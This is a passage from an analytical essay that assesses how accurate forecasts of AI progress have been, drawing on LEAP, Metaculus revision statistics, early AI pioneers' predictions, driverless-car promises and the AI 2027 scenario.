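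Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The median is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion of December 2025, not roughly five times as she described it, and implies about the same growth as she had forecast the year before. It may prove too low again, because OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached it by early September. Revenue would have to reach almost $200 billion for the forecast to be too low by the same ratio as the previous year's.

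Cotra's errors on benchmarks changed direction between 2025 and 2026. A correction based on her 2025 results would have lowered her 2026 forecast for FrontierMath, which was already too low.

### The case that almost everyone was too slow

Todd argued in October 2026 that Cotra's second year was typical. His evidence includes the LEAP questions, the mathematics results that researchers had expected to come decades later, and his own record. In March 2025 he published rough expectations for the end of 2026, and he now judges about three of them on track and three or four too slow. Of the five LEAP forecasts he reviewed, three were within his stated ranges and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

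Todd's miss on FrontierMath may be smaller than it looks. He describes his forecast as 32% by the end of 2026, but LEAP's questions covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was for the end of 2025, it was one point above the experts' median and missed by nine points, rather than more than 60.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that he had read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can rise slowly at first and then very quickly in the middle of the range. Forecasters can correct this flaw in method, and Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025.

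His second reason is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Suppose that AI began to improve twice as fast as before and a forecaster expected one and a half times the old pace. Every milestone would then arrive in three-quarters of the forecast time, a log error of −0.29. These errors would all come from the same mistake about the acceleration, however many questions the forecaster answered.

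An acceleration of about this size has some independent support. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. That estimate covers one company and dates from the end of Todd's period, so it can't explain the 2025 errors by itself.

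A single acceleration affecting everything equally does not fit the results well either. SWE-bench scores rose less than the median AI Digest forecast, the use of AI at work grew more slowly than LEAP's experts expected, and Cotra found that progress in logistics and video was only on schedule. The clearest underestimates were in mathematics and revenue. Some forecasters also still underestimated progress after the acceleration had become visible. In January 2026, Cotra raised her time-horizon forecast from just under 20 hours to 24 because of the acceleration, but she considers that adjustment far too small. If forecasters routinely allow for only part of each acceleration, they will underestimate progress for as long as it keeps speeding up and overestimate it once it slows.

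Todd's evidence also relies heavily on forecasts that were not yet due, which makes underestimates easier to detect than overestimates, as in the early gradings of the AI Impacts surveys. A score of 94% already shows that a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low, but overestimates for 2030 cannot be confirmed until then.

Of the outcomes counted, seven were due by the end of 2025: the five AI Digest benchmarks, revenue, and AI-assisted work. The median forecasts were too low for six of them, all but SWE-bench (p = 0.125). Judging work hours by growth instead of level makes the split five to two (p = 0.45). The results lean towards Todd's view that forecasts were too slow, but there are too few to rule out chance. Questions about the end of 2026 will soon add more. One could count against Todd, because his own median forecast for AI companies' revenue in December was $225 billion, about twice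 the late-summer total for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A review that concentrates on mathematics and coding will overstate the general error, because AI advanced unusually fast in those areas. Todd acknowledges that he and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. He also considers AI company leaders slightly too optimistic. The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% of the expected pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%.

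Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his claim about the overall direction. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. In LEAP's reports, the public's forecasts on FrontierMath were well below the experts', but superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts' on FrontierMath and work hours, and slightly higher on METR's time horizon. These forecasts show little of the scepticism that set superforecasters apart in 2022.

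It does appear in their forecasts for driverless taxis, which can't be scored until the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected driverless taxis to provide 2% of American ride-hailing trips by then, while the public expected 5% and the experts 7%. LEAP estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. If it reaches only 1%, all three groups will have overestimated it, the superforecasters by the least.

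## Metaculus: resolved AI questions and moving dates

LEAP and AI Digest collected their forecasts within fixed windows, but Metaculus users can revise a forecast while a question is open. Metaculus therefore has a record of revisions as well as results. Researchers can use the revisions to test for bias even on questions that have not resolved, such as when general AI will arrive.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

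Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. On a yes/no question, users give a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a numeric or date question, they spread their probability over a range of possible answers, and newer questions often let them put some of it outside the range. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has also published a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the result more extreme to correct for common biases.

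Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms. The Baseline score for a yes/no question is

score = 100 × [1 + log₂(p)]

where p is the probability that the user gave to the actual outcome. Answering 50% scores 0. Answering 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Users get the best average score by stating what they really believe. For numeric and date questions, the score depends on how much probability density the user placed at the correct answer. A separate Peer score compares each user with everyone else on the same question.

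Metaculus averages each score over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero, which removes the unfair advantage of early "yes" answers. These scores, like the Brier score, don't show the direction of an error.

### Accuracy on AI questions

Vasco Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, compared the platform's Brier scores with those of Laplace's rule of succession. The rule uses earlier questions in the same categories to estimate each question's chance of "yes" as (1 + number resolved "yes") ÷ (2 + number resolved).

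| Brier score (lower is better) | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The scores for Laplace's rule cover 56 AI questions and 1,372 questions overall. Metaculus's own scores cover 64 and 1,735, because Grilo could not remove grouped questions from them. The Metaculus Prediction improved on the rule by 0.088 on AI questions and 0.125 overall. Alexander reported these gains as 0.88 and 1.25 and said the AI gain was about half the overall gain, but it was 70% of it. The Community Prediction did worse, and its gain on AI questions was less than a third of its overall gain.

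The Metaculus community's AI forecasts were least accurate well before resolution. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reports that the community's Brier score in the "artificial intelligence" category was 0.240 six months ahead and 0.254 a year ahead, about the same as answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction did better, scoring 0.119 and 0.107. However, only 21 questions had forecasts six months ahead, and only 13 a year ahead.

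Metaculus published an analysis in May 2023, partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. On 64 yes/no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182 (lower is better). A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is above 0.207 for any p between about 30% and 70%. In Metaculus' simulations, a community with exactly the right probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A calibration chart showed no clear miscalibration, though a moderate amount could go undetected with only 64 questions.

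The analysis also covered 88 numeric and date questions, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average Brier score over every question of the form "Will the answer be at most x?" The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. The Metaculus Prediction was slightly worse than the community, at 0.103. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, noted that the community had been overconfident on the worst-forecast questions, and that making its forecasts more extreme had made this worse.

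Neither Grilo nor Metaculus tested whether AI progress was faster or slower than forecast.

### Direction on AI questions

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* did test whether errors leaned in one direction. Besides the date questions already described, Dillon examined 41 resolved yes/no questions about whether a development would occur by a deadline. The community's forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's life implied that 17.5 developments would occur, but 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were accurate and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.05. This suggests the community expected progress too soon.

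The result is fragile, since a correlation of 0.1 between questions would change the z-score from about −2.2 to −1.0. The average forecast was 43%, while 27% of the developments happened, but noise alone can create such a gap by pulling the average forecast towards 50%. Dillon also found that some questions resolved negatively for reasons unrelated to ability, for example because nobody tried the task, or because a team met the technical requirement but did not submit the result to a journal.

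The forecasts on Dillon's 16 numeric questions showed no bias toward faster or slower progress, since eight results came in faster than forecast and eight slower. But the forecasts were overconfident. Only two results fell within the community's 50% ranges, where about eight should have. If the ranges had been well calibrated, so few would have landed inside them only 0.2% of the time.

Prieto (2023) analysed a larger set of questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament, which offered cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, Prieto found where the result fell in the forecast distribution, after reversing the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

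Taken together, the 69 results showed no bias. But benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of AI publications grew more slowly than forecast. Economic indicators were also slightly below the forecasts, though not significantly. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories was significant in a regression (p < 0.01), so errors in opposite directions offset each other in the pooled result.

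The benchmark errors are more relevant than those on computing and paper counts. Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing to high graphics-chip prices, which the pandemic and cryptocurrency miners had probably caused. Some questions concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto was 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but thought forecasters had probably begun to learn from it. The benchmark errors come from the same period as the Hypermind crowd's misses on MATH and MMLU, so some of the same surprises affected both sets of forecasts.

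The tournament forecasts were not very informative. Their average log score was 0.70, meaning they typically put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the correct answer as an even spread would have. The average for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times. The tournament forecasts scored lower partly because many of the questions closed more than a year before the answer was known. An earlier series of 34 questions, answered by strong forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 numeric questions and showed no bias.

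There is little newer evidence. Spiro examined eight technology questions from after ChatGPT's launch and 16 from before it. The later questions suggest that forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, as Prieto's benchmarks do, but the earlier ones suggest that they overestimated it, as Dillon's yes/no questions do.

### What revisions can show

Suppose that pₜ is the probability a forecaster gives, at time t, to general AI arriving by some fixed date D. If the forecaster is unbiased,

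expected value of pₜ₊₁, given everything known at time t = pₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds because today's probability should already be an average over the news that might come. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that next month's new model will be impressive. If it is, the forecast will rise to 70%, and if not, the forecast will be 40%. Today's forecast should then be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%, or 49%. If the forecaster says 40% today, the next revision will be either zero or 30 points upwards, for an average of nine points upwards.

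A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests bias. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a blog post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, advises anyone with a hunch about their next revision to consider making it now.

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move. If uncertainty is p × (1 − p), then for an unbiased forecaster

expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in uncertainty

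If a forecast goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, its squared revisions add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but it ends as uncertain as it began. If this happens on many questions, the forecaster is overreacting to news. If a forecast climbs from 50% to 100% in five equal steps, its squared revisions add up to only 0.05, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. Many such climbs would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly. Slow reactions are a bias about the speed of AI only if the steps mostly go in the same direction across questions.

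Grilo applied this second test, developed by the economist Ned Augenblick, to 199 AI questions, using the second half of each question's life so far. Squared revisions averaged 0.0219, while the fall in uncertainty averaged 0.0144. The forecasts moved about 50% more than they should have, compared with 25% more for Metaculus questions in general. Grilo could not reject unbiased updating. Combining the z-scores for the 199 questions gives a p-value of about 0.14 if the questions are independent. The result leans towards overreaction, but squaring removes the sign of each revision, so the test cannot show whether the community expected AI developments too early or too late.

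### Why a median date can drift without bias

The martingale property applies to probabilities, but not to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of reaching a milestone each year, with a median wait of ten years. The chance of arrival in the first year is 6.7%. If the year passes without it, the median wait is still ten years, so the median date moves a year later. The probability of arrival by the original date falls from 50% to 46.4%. If the milestone arrives in the first year, that probability jumps to 100%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 50%, so the forecaster is unbiased.

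While a question is still open, its record covers only years in which the event did not happen. Its median date can therefore move later by up to a year each year without needing a special explanation, as with laundry folding in the AI Impacts surveys. Good news pulls the date earlier, and the drift is slower if forecasters expect the chance of arrival to rise over time. A large move to an earlier date is therefore more informative than an equally large move to a later one.

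### The dates for general AI since 2020

Metaculus has two popular questions on general AI. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The harder one requires a system to give expert answers on any subject, program well and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human.

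The dates below come from Alexander, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity, and Metaculus.

| Question | When forecast | Median date | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | January 2020 | 2055 | 35 |
| Weakly general AI | Mid-2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | 13 |
| Weakly general AI | 2021 | About 2048 | 27 |
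| Weakly general AI | 2023 | January 2026 | 3 |
| Weakly general AI | After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | 1.3 |
| General AI | Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| General AI | January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| General AI | After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 | 4.5 |

Most of the fall between 2021 and 2023 happened around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its PaLM language model. PaLM used much the same methods as GPT-3 but more computing power, and it improved about as much as earlier research on scaling had predicted. Some forecasters said that this confirmation justified a large revision. One top-100 forecaster replied that the community had been badly out of line with the field beforehand. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 moved the date much afterwards.

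Alexander thinks the community overreacted to GPT-3, since it cut about 20 years from its forecast and then added 15 back for almost no reason. The forecast later fell again, so the first cut now looks more reasonable, and the mistake may have been adding the 15 years back.

After 2023, the forecast date in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved 20 months later in about three years. It seems to have moved gradually, since the median was December 2026 when 1,554 people had answered and May 2027 when 1,663 had. The date moved by less than the time that passed, so the expected wait kept shrinking. The 2023 forecast was still too early by the question's own rules, because the question remained open after January 2026. A more lenient grader might object that AI could do most of the tasks by then, and that nobody had tested one system on all of them.

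The median date for the harder question moved in both directions within 18 months. During 2025, it moved later by 28 months. According to 80,000 Hours, people had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but it largely did not. The gains had also come mostly from letting models think for longer, which was too expensive to repeat on the same scale. After rapid releases in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, the date moved earlier by three years.

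These moves look smaller as probabilities. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles gives a chance of general AI by November 2030 of just under 50% at the start of 2025, about 33% a year later, and 50% after mid-May 2026. Part of the drop would be expected even without bad news, because a forecaster who began at 46%, including 8% for 2025, should have gone down to 41% when that year ended without general AI. The rest of the drop, followed by an almost complete recovery, resembles overreaction. However, an unbiased forecaster would also lower and then raise the estimate if discouraging news happened to come before encouraging news.

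80,000 Hours suggested in February 2026 that opinion had probably overshot in both directions. Todd later found that most forecasts over those 18 months predicted slower progress than occurred. This counts against the claim that opinion overshot towards early dates, though his finding concerns nearer milestones than general AI.

Forecasters also have little to gain from keeping these dates current. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If general AI arrived in August 2030, Metaculus' averaging rule would count ten years of forecasts and 169 years of zeros, so even an excellent forecaster would receive about 6% of the usual score. The Lego requirement also makes revisions harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other abilities, so a revision may reflect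 news about robots more than news about AI's ability to do office work.

### A trend or a few swings

The weakly general date is now about 27 years earlier than in January 2020, which looks like strong evidence that the first forecasts were too slow. A rough test compares the total change with the size of the separate moves:

z = total change ÷ √(sum of squared changes)

The logarithm of the wait is a suitable scale because it stays level when nothing happens and the chance of arrival is constant. The four changes in the table are about −1.0, +0.7, −2.2 and −0.8. Their sum is −3.3 and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.7, so z is −1.2, which is weak evidence of a trend. Measuring from peak to trough makes the separate moves look larger, so a test with dates fixed in advance might give a stronger result. But it could not be much stronger with so few moves, because even four equal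 steps towards earlier dates would give a z of only −2.0.

An unbiased forecast can also undergo a large revision. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a one-in-four chance that larger language models would keep improving, bringing general AI by about 2030, and a three-in-four chance that progress would take several more decades. Strong results from larger models would then move the median date decades earlier, while weak results would move it later. Only one of these revisions could happen.

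The harder question adds little independent evidence. Alexander noticed that the two questions' dates had moved more or less together for as long as both had existed. Other forecasters' dates moved with them. In FutureSearch's comparison of prominent forecasters, only Todd's date for AI doing most cognitive work moved earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were reacting to the same releases, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single revision would be.

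Questions with nearer deadlines on a wider range of subjects would make a better test. An analyst could restate all 199 of Grilo's AI questions so that a higher probability meant faster progress, then average the forecast revisions over fixed periods, including the final jump to 0% or 100% on questions that resolved. A positive average in several separate periods would suggest that the community had underestimated the pace of progress.

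## Predictions that expected AI too soon

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and mathematical performance have been too low. The best-known errors in the other direction date from the 1950s and 1960s, when several founders of the field predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades. More recent examples include predictions about driverless cars, a scenario called AI 2027, and public promises by company leaders.

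### Human-level AI by 1980

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the early predictions and read them in context. The table gives four of them, by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and the mathematician I.J. Good. The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The other three had not come true as of December 2026, so their errors are minimums.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Forecast wait (years) | Wait so far (years) | Log error |
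|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 10 | 40 | +1.39 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | 20 | 66 | At least +1.19 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines will design ever better machines from about 1978 | 16 | 64 | At least +1.39 |
| Good | 1970 | A machine will far surpass any human intellect by about 1994 | 24 | 56 | At least +0.85 |

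These waits were 2.3 to 4 times as long as forecast, whereas forecasts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers typically missed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

The original texts are more cautious than the quotations suggest. Writers often date Simon's 20-year prediction to 1965, but that is the year a book reprinted it. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their economic advantage in rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI in the modern sense. In 1959, Good wrote that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, assuming someone built one within a century. He thought that was only "odds on", or more likely than not. Given the chance that nobody would build one in that time, his median date must have been later than 1979.

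Good also kept predicting a similar wait, as researchers later did for laundry folding. In 1959 he said the great advance was 20 years away, in 1962 he said 16 years, and in 1970 he said 24. These predictions all come from one person and concern one event.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may never have made the most quoted prediction. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it, and the same article credited a Stanford robot with abilities it did not have. If the quotation is genuine, its log error is at least +2.3, far larger than any in the table. In 1967 Minsky had made a vaguer prediction in his own writing, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. On any normal meaning of "generation", that prediction had failed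 by about 2000.

After about 1973, few experts published such dates. A later search of the literature found only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the human brain's computing power and extrapolated when computers would match it. Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs, though it is sometimes treated as a second wave of failed predictions. Senior researchers had learned from the earlier disappointment and warned their younger colleagues against exaggeration.

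### A database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, any year the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group. If a prediction was about AI somewhat above or below human level, he used its date unchanged.

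Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of 62 from experts and 13 of 33 from non-experts), and concluded that experts showed no special insight. They also tested whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

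The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the forecasters' real occupations.

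| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general-purpose AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups were small, but their opinions clearly differed. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to make a career of it, so the high share in the top row may be due to who chose the field. The recount does not measure which group was more accurate, because the event has not happened yet.

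The MIRI database of AI predictions is weak evidence that forecast errors lean in one direction. By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. A sign test on 15 predictions that were too soon and none that were too late would give p = 0.00006, but all 15 concern the same event, so they are closer to one observation than to 15. Also, no prediction could be shown to be too late while human-level AI did not yet exist. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, in which the median date for AI becoming more likely than not is 2037. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, most of the dates in the same database will have been too late.

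In the cleaned data, all six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait for AI than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. Apart from these, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. AI Impacts also found that public statements put human-level AI roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, as we would expect if people with exciting dates are keener to publish them.

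### What computer scientists expected in 1972

One surviving survey from the period polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI in 1972. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers for the five options as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. It labels these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

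The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022, which gives a log error of +0.08 so far. This may slightly understate the error, because the poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, and somebody who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. Muehlhauser treats the 50-year answers as covering everything from 20 to 50 years. Spreading them evenly over that range would move the median to about 42 years and the log error to +0.25. With either median, the typical respondent has been far less wrong than Simon or Good.

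Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that the poll deserves more weight than the quotations. The poll had 63 respondents, while the database contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong reduced each group to its median member, so all 63 respondents together counted as one prediction. Grace also notes that the median predicted wait for AI was longer in 1972 than in almost all later surveys, which typically gave 30 to 40 years.

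The poll is still a poor guide to what the field expected in its first decade. By 1972, researchers had seen 16 years of disappointing progress, and a critical report had ended American government funding for machine translation. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper barely describes the method and doesn't make clear who ran the poll. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London, who may not have been typical.

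The poll counts heavily against the claim that the whole field was wildly optimistic until the 1970s. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to give one. The famous predictions show that some leading researchers expected AI much too soon, while the poll suggests that by 1972 the average researcher expected it only slightly too soon.

### Driverless cars

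Forecasts of driverless cars are more useful in one respect, because service has begun and some of the errors can be measured in full. The outcomes below are as of 1 January 2026, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks published his yearly review of the industry, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Brooks (2026) judged Google's sister company Waymo the clear leader in the United States and Amazon's Zoox a distant second, and he did not consider Tesla's service truly operational. Where a forecast named a year, the log error is calculated with the end of that year as the deadline.

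| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | +0.47 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | +0.76 |
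| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Not achieved | At least +0.55 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Not achieved | At least +1.37 |

Brin predicted when driverless cars would first operate, and they took 1.6 times as long as he expected. General Motors took just over twice as long as it predicted, even if we ignore its plan to operate at scale. It suspended Cruise's service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. Ford and Musk promised large numbers of vehicles, which are much further off. LEAP estimates that four years after Waymo's public launch, driverless taxis still provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips.

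The meaning of "driverless" has also narrowed. Brooks recalls that people originally imagined a family car that anyone could own and send anywhere, but the term now usually means a taxi service in selected cities. Waymo's taxis also still request human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that stationary cars blocked junctions. A strict grader could say that fully independent cars have not yet arrived, which would make all four errors larger.

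Brooks's own forecasts are less likely to have been picked because they failed. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He was reacting to what he saw as immense hype (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*), and many readers thought him very pessimistic. Eight years later, he judged that his predictions had held up well but were, overall, a little too optimistic. He grades himself, and this verdict covers spaceflight as well as cars. Many of his dates were also of the form "no earlier than", so a late arrival does not strictly contradict them. Still, Brooks set out to correct the hype and was slightly too optimistic himself, so hindsight alone is unlikely to explain the industry's record.

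The four company forecasts all depended on making software safe in rare situations, which proved harder than expected, so they don't count as four independent pieces of evidence. They were also closer to targets than to median estimates. A company that announces a launch for 2021 usually means that it will launch then if the work goes to plan, and the wish to attract investors gives it a reason to announce an optimistic date. Launches announced this way are therefore likely to be late, whatever the engineers privately believe.

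Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiology also combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about how widely it would be used. He said that deep learning would overtake radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training new radiologists. He was arguably right about reading one kind of scan. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. But radiologists do much more than read one kind of scan, and the advice to stop training them was much too early.

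### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its figures allow a check long before the final date. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, based their figure of 65% for 2025 on a pace multiplier:

pace = time the scenario took to reach the observed level ÷ time it actually took

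In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. If the pace stays constant, the log error is −ln(pace). At 65% of the predicted pace, the log error is +0.43, and an event predicted to take one year would take about 18 months.

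The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Revenue then exceeded the scenario by a wider margin. Todd notes that the scenario's largest company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

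The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Grouping the predictions by subject first, so that computing counts only once, gives 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer grouping because they consider computing less informative than AI's abilities. That is reasonable, but the choice moves the log error from +0.17 to as much as +0.54. Averaging within a category can also hide differences. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the two explained that a figure of 80% for company finances averaged revenue, which was ahead of schedule, with valuation, which was behind.

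Some of the apparent delay comes from corrected starting points. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025, before a METR experiment suggested that the tools could slow programmers down. Lowering that estimate made later progress look smaller, which the group said arguably made the grading too harsh. A graph published with the scenario also contained an error. METR's time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the faulty curve, but 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

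In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as the working figure. The increase does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the update left out the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been much slower than predicted. The largest remaining miss was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the chosen survey, though the authors wondered whether they had picked a poor measure.

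### A scenario is not a median forecast

The AI 2027 scenario was not its authors' median forecast, so a pace below 100% does not show that they expected AI too soon. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the key events had moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Most of the other authors had later medians. Alexander, one of that group, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario. If that is right, there was about a four in five chance that events would turn out slower than the scenario.

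When a few very long waits are possible, the most likely wait (the mode) is shorter than the median wait. For example, if a forecaster's uncertainty about the logarithm of a wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, the mode is only 61% as long as the median. If an unbiased forecaster wrote a scenario around the mode, and events then followed the median exactly, progress would be at 61% of the scenario's pace.

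Similar arithmetic gives the pace implied by each author's own median forecast. Counting from April 2025, the scenario's date of mid-2027 was 27 months away and Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was 39 months away, so his median implied about 69% of the scenario's pace. The measured 65% to 75% is almost exactly what he should have expected. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario has one in March 2027. His median therefore implied a pace of about 37%, and progress so far has been much faster than that. This comparison assumes steady progress to the end, which neither of them believed, but it suggests that the scenario's shortfall is not good evidence of a bias towards early dates.

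In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that events had moved ahead of the scenario on one important measure. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and METR had estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November.

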